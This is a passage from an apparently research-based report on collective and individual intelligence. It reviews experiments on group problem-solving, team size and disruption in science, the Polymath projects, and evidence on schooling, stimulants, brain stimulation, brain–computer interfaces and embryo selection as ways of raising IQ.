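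Even an undisputed c factor would only rank groups against each other. Suppose group A's members score 10, 12 and 20 alone and 15 together, while group B's members score 5, 6 and 7 alone and 9 together. Group A ranks higher, but only group B does better than its best member. *Collective intelligence in teams* therefore treats the c factor and "synergy", the gain from working together, as separate lines of research, and only the second addresses how intelligence can exceed a single mind.

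### Groups and their best members

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied this with a code-breaking problem. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum such as A + D and receives the answer in letters, then guesses what a letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. The aim is to work out the code in as few trials as possible. A good question can save several trials. For example, the ten digits add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters immediately learns which letters stand for 4 and 5.

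Laughlin and colleagues had 760 students solve problems alone or in groups of two to five. They report in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) that groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and asked more complex questions. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. According to Scientific American, pairs did only as well as two people working separately. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006), Wiley and Jensen also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on similar problems.

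This is good evidence that a group can outperform its best member without specialisation, since the students had no special roles or training. One member could suggest a better question and the others could check the logic. But a trio that takes as long as an individual over each trial uses three times as much thinking time, so the result does not show that three people are better than one person with the same total thinking time.

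The gain also depends on the problem. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) reports an earlier experiment in which people had to work out a hidden rule. Groups of four proposed correct rules only about as well as the second-best of four individuals, but they were as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules.

*The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, difficulty and group size. They did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone in only 26% of the combinations, and on average in only five of the 20 tasks. Group results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

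The best individual in a group is a hard standard to beat, because researchers identify that person only after scoring everyone, and part of the lead may be luck. An employer would have to choose someone in advance, so a group that does better than a random member but worse than its best one may still be the safer choice.

Groups did especially well at making words from a set of letters and solving anagrams. In these tasks, everyone can search at once and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Groups gained little or nothing when writing advertisements, where members can argue at length about which slogan is better. They also did badly at a game of hitting moles as they popped up, and their disadvantage grew as the game got harder. But in a task of assigning students to rooms, harder versions favoured groups over the average individual.

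The researchers had online workers rate every task on features such as whether it has a provably correct answer. They built a statistical model from 15 tasks and tested it on the other five. Having a provably correct answer was the best predictor of a group advantage, followed by the need for creative ideas. Uncertainty about whether a solution would work predicted a smaller advantage. The ranking of these features is tentative because there were 24 features and only 20 tasks. A traditional classification of tasks predicted the group advantage no better than ignoring the task. Woolley's team had used the same classification to choose a wide range of tasks, so its tests may have covered less of what groups do than intended.

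The result for creative tasks is compatible with decades of research on brainstorming, which found that people who talk to each other produce fewer ideas than the same number working separately. A group can produce more ideas than its best member would alone, but still fewer than its members would separately. When asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as their best member would have. Three people working separately could produce nearly three times as many as that member, if they were equally good and never had the same idea.

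Laboratory experiments can't show that teams beat the best individual in only a quarter of real jobs, because the tasks are short and people can do them with hardly any training. Becker, Murphy and Garicano expect the largest gains where each skill takes years to learn, and these experiments leave out such work. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can do an operation that neither could safely do alone, and experiments with untrained students can't reproduce that. Laboratory groups also avoid some of the problems of institutions, such as office politics and employees who protect their own careers. Short experiments among strangers are more useful for studying how groups work, such as whether people recognise a correct answer, than for measuring how much a hospital or a company gains by having many members.

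### When members know different things

Some experiments imitate specialisation by giving each group member different information. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best given all the facts, and 83% of the groups chose that candidate when every member had them.

In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the best candidate's eight good points among the members, so that each member knew only two, while everyone knew the candidate's bad points. Each group still had all the facts between its members, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. The members mostly discussed the facts they all knew, and those facts favoured another candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

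In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information.

This happens for several reasons. Four people can mention a fact that all four know, but only one can mention a fact that nobody else knows. Members also tend to argue for the choice they had made before the discussion, and they trust a fact more when someone else confirms it. A review of about 4,800 groups, which the website Mempowered summarises, found that members communicated better when told to find the correct or best answer than when told to reach agreement.

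Hidden-profile experiments are a serious problem for the idea that specialisation is enough to make a group intelligent. The groups had specialised knowledge and could talk freely, yet most would have done better if one person had read all the facts. However, experimenters choose the facts so that the shared ones point to the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary decisions.

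Institutions can also reduce the problem. In a 1995 experiment, Stasser and two colleagues gave groups a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when everyone knew who had extra clues about which suspect. Job titles similarly show who knows what, so a doctor worried about a drug knows to ask the pharmacist.

### When people see each other's guesses

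A group can average its guesses without discussing them, but people who see each other's guesses no longer guess independently. Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this effect in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year, and could revise each estimate four times. Some saw the others' estimates or the group's average between rounds. Their guesses became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's average didn't get significantly closer to the truth.

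Seeing other people's guesses did make individual students more accurate, even though it did little to improve the crowd's estimate. By Page's identity, if the guesses become less diverse and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. The psychologist Simon Farrell made this point about the data later that year.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and put most of them in networks of 40. In some networks, each person saw the average guess of four others. The guesses in these networks became more alike, as in Zurich, but the average of all 40 also became more accurate.

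This happened because people whose guesses were already good tended to change them less. Suppose the true number is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If the person who guessed 160 moves halfway to the average and the others don't move, the guesses become 100, 130 and 145, and the average falls to 125, which is closer to the true number.

In other networks, everyone saw the guess of one central person, who had no special knowledge and was influential only because of their position. The average then moved toward that person's guess and more often became less accurate. The experiment suggests that a group's accuracy depends less on whether people influence each other than on whether the influential ones are right. The Zurich study may also have missed an improvement because it had only 12 groups of 12 people.

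In many organisations, the most senior person speaks first, which resembles a centralised network. But senior people may be in that position because they know more, so the experiment can't show whether their influence usually does harm.

### Keeping and losing skills

Henrich's model of cultural evolution predicts that larger groups are better at keeping complicated skills. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 366 men, who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Every player first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over the following rounds, the players chose which to make and could learn from others in their group. In larger groups, skills deteriorated less and improved more often, and both skills were more likely to survive to the end.

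The players could see how well the others had done, so they could easily learn from the best. Vaesen and colleagues dispute the assumption that people in small societies learn this way. The experiment therefore shows that the process can work when people copy the best performer, but not that Tasmanians learned this way.

Experiments with laboratory "generations", in which participants learn from earlier ones, have had mixed results on whether having more people to learn from helps. In 2010, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that people making paper aeroplanes gained nothing from having more predecessors to learn from. A paper aeroplane may be simple enough to learn from one good example. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar software. Over ten generations, skill increased when each newcomer could learn from five predecessors,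 but not when they could learn from only one.

Contact with more people can also be harmful. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of six to develop remedies for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. Players could improve their remedies along different paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from more than one. When everyone could see everyone else's work, groups tended to copy an early success and follow a single path. Other groups were split into pairs that worked separately and occasionally exchanged members, and these groups explored more paths and developed more complex remedies.

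This complicates Muthukrishna and Henrich's argument that more contact between people leads to more innovation. Some contact is necessary to combine discoveries, but too much too early can leave a group with nothing different to combine. The pairs gained from temporary specialisation, which came from what they happened to try first rather than from differences in talent.

In 2019, Derex and colleagues also tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. Participants adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each, and everyone after the first saw the last two attempts of the person before them. The wheels became faster from one person to the next, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory.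 This didn't make the wheels any faster, because the theories usually covered only part of the physics, and people who received them explored the rest less.

These chains resemble the Sumerian grain office, which worked better than any of its scribes could have explained. But one person making all 25 attempts might have produced just as good a wheel, whereas nobody lives long enough to develop alone a skill that took centuries.

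## Records of research teams and specialists

Laboratory experiments leave out work that takes years of training, but published research includes a great deal of it. Papers and patents list their authors and citations, so investigators can compare tens of millions of real teams. The main weakness of these records is that nobody assigned people to teams at random.

### The growth of teams

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million US patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The share of papers with more than one author also rose from 19% to 57% in mathematics and from 17.5% to 51.5% in the social sciences, so expensive equipment can't fully explain the growth of teams. In the arts and humanities, people working alone still wrote over 90% of papers.

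Teams also attracted more citations. In science and engineering, their papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s the most heavily cited papers were more likely to have a single author, but by the end of the period a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to reach 1,000 citations. Leaving out self-citations reduced teams' advantage by only 5–10%, even though teams have more people to cite their own work.

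In the 1990s, papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as papers with one, which is 13% fewer per author. These figures don't compare equal amounts of working time, because researchers usually work on several papers at once and the records don't include how much time each author spent on each paper.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, attributed the growth of teams to the limit on how much one person has time to learn. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, while each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can discover anything new. Newcomers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field. Those who choose a narrower field can't complete as many projects alone, so they need colleagues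 who know the other fields involved.

Suppose a field takes six years to learn, and people start at 20 and retire at 65. If the amount to learn doubles, a newcomer can study for 12 years and have 33 years left for research instead of 39. Or the newcomer can spend six years learning half the field and find a partner who has learned the other half. Jones gives the microprocessor as a real example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, whereas Federico Faggin did.

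Jones looked for these responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between patents.

Jones also compared fields by how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent, counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more earlier knowledge, teams were larger and solo inventors changed fields less. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required much more study for the same income, so inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more instead of studying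 longer.

The evidence on age is the weakest, because Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger, though it doesn't obviously explain why people working alone changed fields less. The patents fit Becker and Murphy's prediction that specialisation increases as knowledge grows, and are good evidence that a human limit, the time it takes to learn, pushed people to specialise.

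### Falling research productivity

If Benjamin Jones is right, each researcher achieves less as knowledge grows, and progress can keep its pace only if more people do research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Charles Jones (who introduced λ) and colleagues found that this has happened in many industries. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers.

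Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. They added up what semiconductor firms and their equipment suppliers spent on research, and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chips kept improving at the same rate, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Counting the industry's spending more broadly or more narrowly gives falls of 8-fold to 26-fold.

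Research productivity fell in farming, medicine and more than 85% of the firms sampled. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

Falling returns like these are why Holme doubts that collective intelligence scales well. Duplicated work probably explains part of the fall, but it could explain all of it only if λ were zero, which would mean that the extra researchers achieved nothing. With λ = 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues try, 18 times as many researchers achieve 8.7 times as much, so chips would have improved 8.7 times as fast if the problem had stayed equally hard.

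More likely, the problem became harder. Chipmakers went from a 10,000-nanometre manufacturing process in 1971 to one they called 14-nanometre in 2014, and had to overcome new physical obstacles along the way. The burden of knowledge may have contributed too, because each engineer had more to learn. The spending figures can't separate these causes, and they don't show how fast the same researchers would have progressed if better organised.

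Whether progress is getting harder also depends on what counts as the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calculates that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first, so the need for many more researchers isn't surprising. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher has become vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

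### Small teams and disruption

A large team may be good at improving chips but less likely to invent their replacement. Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 50 million papers, patents and pieces of software in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), and published a later version in *Nature* in 2019. James Evans is also the first author of the *Science* essay that argues for the social origins of intelligence.

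They used an index based on whether later authors still cite the work that a paper built on:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The score ranges from −1, when every later paper that cites it also cites its references, to 1, when later papers cite it and never its references. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which had two authors, scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, which had more than 200, scores −0.017.

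Wu and colleagues found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to become known. About two-thirds of the difference in disruption remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and accounted for subject.

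*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) illustrates a serious flaw in the index with the same two papers. The DNA paper cites six earlier works and the genome paper cites 452. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one work on it.

Suppose eight later papers cite a paper, six without its references and two with them, while 12 others cite only its references. Its score is (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2. If the paper had listed more references, two of the six might also have cited one of the additions, and another 24 papers might have cited only the additions. The score would then be (4 − 4)/44 = 0, though the paper's discovery is the same. Larger teams cite more references, and both teams and reference lists have grown over time. After adjusting for such changes, Petersen and colleagues found that team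 size had a tiny effect, which became positive at eight or more authors.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had followed citations for only five years. When Lin, Li and Wu followed them for ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, then ran 320 versions of the analysis to see how much such choices matter. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 69% of them. Of the 60 versions they considered most defensible, 58 gave that result, but even the largest effect was less than 2% of a standard deviation for each additional team member.

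The dispute resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. On this index, which runs from −1 to 1, single authors averaged 0.19 and teams of ten or more averaged 0.25. It distinguished Nobel Prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index did. The Nobel papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades.

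Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, responded with the example of a Nobel-winning 1995 paper about making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium. Another group had made one from rubidium shortly before. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits an extension of earlier work, but the new one gives it +0.61. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

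If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both. The score for that reference is therefore at least (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, whatever the paper contributed. Heavily cited papers tend to have many such references. This could explain why the new index distinguishes Nobel papers so well, and perhaps why it gives large teams higher scores, since their papers attract more citations.

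Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than single authors to write papers that strongly develop earlier work. But they did not test in the same way whether small teams write more of the most disruptive papers. Reference lists bias the old index and the new one appears to favour popular papers, so neither is a good basis for deciding how large teams should be. The most careful estimate, by Leibel and Bornmann, is that team size makes very little difference to the old index.

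Errors in the databases can matter more than the choice of index. Park and colleagues (2023) reported a long decline in disruption across science. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attribute this decline to papers whose references were missing from the database. A paper with no references scores 1 once anyone cites it, and such records were more common for older papers. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park and colleagues reply that a substantial decline remains without these records.

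### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can divide the work very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what. In their classification, leaders designed, directed or wrote up the research, and supporting members did tasks such as collecting data or providing comments. If three of a paper's ten authors are leaders, its ratio of leaders to all authors is 0.3. Teams with a high ratio are flat, and those with a low ratio are hierarchical.

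Xu and colleagues then trained a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Flat teams combined ideas in more unusual ways, and their papers received more citations in the long run. Hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas, their papers received more citations in the first ten years, and their leaders published more. The differences remained when the same person moved between teams of the same size.

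Flat teams can still specialise, since two people who help design a study may know different things while sharing the thinking about the project as a whole. This is consistent with the doubts about iterated amplification, in which nobody may see two connected parts of a problem together. But Xu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. A routine project may simply need one person with a plan and many people to collect data.

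By one estimate, the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. The contribution statements used for this estimate begin only in 2003, so the earlier part of the trend depends on a model. *Not Just Large* (2026), which draws on 150,817 papers with contribution statements, finds that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers.

### Who joins a team and who gets cited

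Comparing papers by the same scientist controls for differences in talent between people, but not for differences between projects. A scientist may pursue a strange idea alone because nobody will fund it, and join a large team for a project with an obvious next step. The papers would then differ even if team size had no effect. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with money from major government funders were no more disruptive than large teams, which hints that the advantage of other small teams may come from freedom from a funder's plan, or from the kind of idea that funders reject.

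Lists of authors are an imperfect record of who did the work. Laboratories may now list technicians as authors when in 1955 they would only have thanked them, which makes teams seem to have grown more than they have. Failed projects often leave no paper, so the records can't show whether large teams fail more often than small ones.

Citation counts are also hard to interpret. Leibel and Bornmann note that authors cite papers to criticise them, to support a point in passing or because everyone else does. A paper with ten authors also has ten people to tell their colleagues about it, which can bring in citations even if none of the ten cites it again. Teams' papers are therefore cited more partly because more people hear about them, and nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect is.

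### Polymath

The Polymath projects avoid some of these problems because their participants worked in public. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a mathematical problem together. He thought a group might have an advantage because finding the right idea takes luck, people know different things, and some are better at proposing ideas while others are better at criticising them. He asked participants to post small, unfinished thoughts instead of working alone for weeks.

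Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, it implies that on a noughts and crosses board with a great many dimensions, nobody can fill any fixed share of the squares without completing a line. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. After 37 days he announced that the group had probably found one. By then, 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments.

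Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur studied the project's comments in 2011 and found that a few people wrote most of them, though almost everyone contributed something influential. Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medallists, were among the most active. The project combined pooling with specialisation, since anyone could try any part of the problem but brought their own knowledge to it. It had no control group, so nobody knows how long Gowers or Tao would have taken alone.

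In a later project, individuals and a group improved on each other's work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 70 million apart. A Polymath group reduced this to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and the group combined it with its own techniques to reach 246. The two largest advances came from individuals who built on earlier published work, while the group was very good at improving existing methods.

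Other Polymath projects stalled. In 2010, one began working on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every endless sequence of +1s and −1s contains evenly spaced terms with an arbitrarily large sum, positive or negative. The group simplified the problem but could not solve it. Tao solved it in 2015, using that simplification, a new theorem by two other mathematicians, and a suggestion from a reader of his blog.

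## Trials and estimates of enhancing individual brains

If a treatment could make other people at least as able as exceptional mathematicians like Zhang, Maynard and Tao, intelligence could grow without larger or better organised groups. Most studies of such treatments report gains in IQ points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A treatment that raises someone's score from 100 to 110 may be very useful to them, but many people already score 110, and a treatment would have to produce abilities that nobody has now to exceed the human limit.

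### Schooling

The best-supported way to raise test scores is to keep people at school for longer. Children who do well on tests tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore combined only studies that try to separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability, with 142 estimates covering 615,812 people.

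Some of these studies used changes in the law. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but not everywhere at once, so researchers could compare the army intelligence test scores of men from different districts. Across all studies of this kind, an extra year added 2.1 points on average. Other studies compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. In these studies, the extra year added 5.2 points, but the children were only about ten when they took the tests, and no study had checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

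Another group of studies followed people for decades and adjusted for a test they had taken in childhood. These studies estimated a gain of 1.2 points per year of education, and even that may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds that the effect of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for errors in the tests. Suppose future university students are 10 points ahead at age 12, but adjusting for the noisy childhood test removes only 8 of those points. The other 2 will look like an effect of university even if university had none.

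It is also unclear what schooling improves. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten different tests at 70. Education was associated with better specific skills but not with better general ability, so schooling may improve only the particular skills it teaches.

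If each extra year of schooling always added 2 IQ points, ten years would add 20. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the benefit to level off eventually, but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this. Longer schooling also leaves less time for work, a problem Jones described for inventors.

### Rising and falling test scores

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated a rise of 2.8 points a decade. At that rate, scores would rise 28 points in a century, and an average person today would have outscored about 97% of people a hundred years ago.

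Genes can't have changed fast enough to explain the rise in IQ scores over the past century. Better nutrition, fewer childhood infections and more schooling probably all contributed. But the rise greatly overstates how much less intelligent people were a century ago. The gains were larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or general knowledge, and Flynn thought that people had mostly become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

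The rise has since reversed in some places. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the men born around 1975 and then fell. Scores also rose and fell among brothers, so a change in which families have children doesn't explain the decline. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that scores fell between 2006 and 2018 in verbal reasoning and in puzzles with letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating objects. Their data came from volunteers on a website, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed.

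The Flynn effect is good evidence that ordinary changes in how people live can raise a whole population's IQ scores by nearly two standard deviations. It is much weaker evidence about the upper limit of individual intelligence. Nobody has shown that the best mathematicians of 2000 were more able than those of 1900, and removing hunger and disease would mainly help people those problems had held back.

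### Stimulants

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamines for attention disorders and modafinil for excessive sleepiness. Some healthy people take these drugs to work or study better. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the trials in healthy adults and found an average benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.1 for modafinil and none for dextroamphetamine. On the IQ scale, 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points, and the effect lasts only until the drug wears off.

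The review *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the most consistent benefit of amphetamine and methylphenidate is better memory for material after a delay. The trial *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* found that the drug improved participants' sense of wellbeing but had no effect on any mental ability. Many participants had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests without the drug, so those tests could hardly have shown an improvement.

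Most real work is harder than such tests. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 adults the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable combination of items that stays under a weight limit. At each of four visits, participants took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

The drugs made people try harder but less effectively. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They found the best combination about half the time with or without drugs, but on the drugs the average value of their solutions fell slightly and each move gained them less. Their first attempts to fill the knapsack were more random. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

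That trial was small and tested single, fairly high doses. In chess, more effort sometimes helped. Andreas Franke and colleagues reported in 2017 that 39 players thought longer on stimulants and lost more games by running out of time, so their overall results did not improve. When the researchers excluded games lost on time, players did better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on a placebo. Stimulants seem to change how long and how hard people think, which can't add much for someone who is already rested and motivated.

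### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, and hobbyists can build the equipment at home. It may help one ability at the expense of another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh stimulated people learning to work with numbers. Stimulating one brain area helped them learn but made what they had learned less automatic, and stimulating another had the opposite effects.

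The average benefit of electrical brain stimulation may be close to zero. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues combined studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any mental ability they examined. Critics replied that the studies were too different to combine, so a few protocols may still work. Results are more promising for decline in older people, and young adults may have less to gain. In 2022 Robert Reinhart's group gave alternating current to people aged 65 to 88 on four consecutive days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later.

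### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into words or commands. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used implanted electrodes to communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with around 150 in normal speech. About one word in four was wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a system that was slower, at about 32 words a minute, but got more than 97% of words right.

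At one bit per character, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, or half the rate of an expert typist. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

These devices can greatly help people with paralysis, but no published trial has shown an implant raising a healthy person's ability above normal. Few surgeons would try, because operating on a healthy brain risks bleeding and infection for an uncertain benefit. The nearest result is from 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded brain activity while epilepsy patients remembered things correctly, then used it to design stimulation patterns that improved the patients' scores on memory tests by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less.

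Faster connections may not help much either. If deliberate thought proceeds at around 10 bits a second, an implant that could transmit a million bits a second would usually have nothing to send. In the other direction, the eyes already deliver far more information than anyone can think about. An implant could connect its owner to a powerful AI, but most of the extra thinking would happen outside the brain, as it does when someone uses a phone.

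### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each. A polygenic score adds up the effects of thousands of small genetic differences, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait in large samples. Parents who want a child with a higher IQ could then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo is

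gain = (expected maximum of n random draws) × (standard deviation of siblings' predicted scores)

For draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean with five embryos and 1.54 with ten.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, a correlation of 0.21. Its IQ predictions have a standard deviation of 0.21 × 15, or 3.1 points, across the population. Sibling embryos share much of their DNA, so their scores have only half the variance and a standard deviation of 3.1/√2, or 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of five embryos is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above average, a gain of 1.16 × 2.2, or about 2.6 points. Karavani and colleagues also simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found gains of about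 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

Polygenic scores have improved since then, and in tests on siblings, one recent commercial score had a standardised effect of 0.36 on a short reasoning test, or about 0.45 after correcting for the test's unreliability. Its makers keep part of their method secret, so outsiders can't fully check it. Other scores may do worse. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* found that much of the predictive power of cognitive scores comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings.

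The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even the best possible score of this type would explain only 14% of the variance in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit for common genetic differences at 33% or more. The estimates differ partly because of whether they use comparisons within families and whether they correct for noisy tests. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) was more optimistic, assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. The table applies the formula to each assumption.

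| Accuracy of the score | Standard deviation among siblings | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Recent commercial score, uncorrected | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Recent commercial score, corrected for test noise | 4.8 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Limit according to The Infinitesimal | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Limit according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
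| Shulman and Bostrom | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The gain from selecting among more embryos grows slowly. Karavani and colleagues calculate that 1,000 embryos would give 1.7 times the gain of ten. Their formula is an approximation, and using the exact expected maximum raises the figure to 2.1 times, which is still a small increase for a hundred times as many embryos.

The gain is also only an average. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who choose among ten embryos using a better score, one that explains 15% of the variance. Their child's expected IQ is 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below 100. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that in real families with about ten adult children each, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families. It adds that some embryos never lead to a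 birth, that scores predict less well for people without European ancestry, and that choosing for several traits at once reduces the gain in each.

### Repeated selection

Choosing among a couple's embryos only makes a good outcome more likely, since the couple could have had the same child by chance. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, combine them with those from another selected embryo, and choose again among the resulting embryos, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom projected gains of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 after ten rounds.

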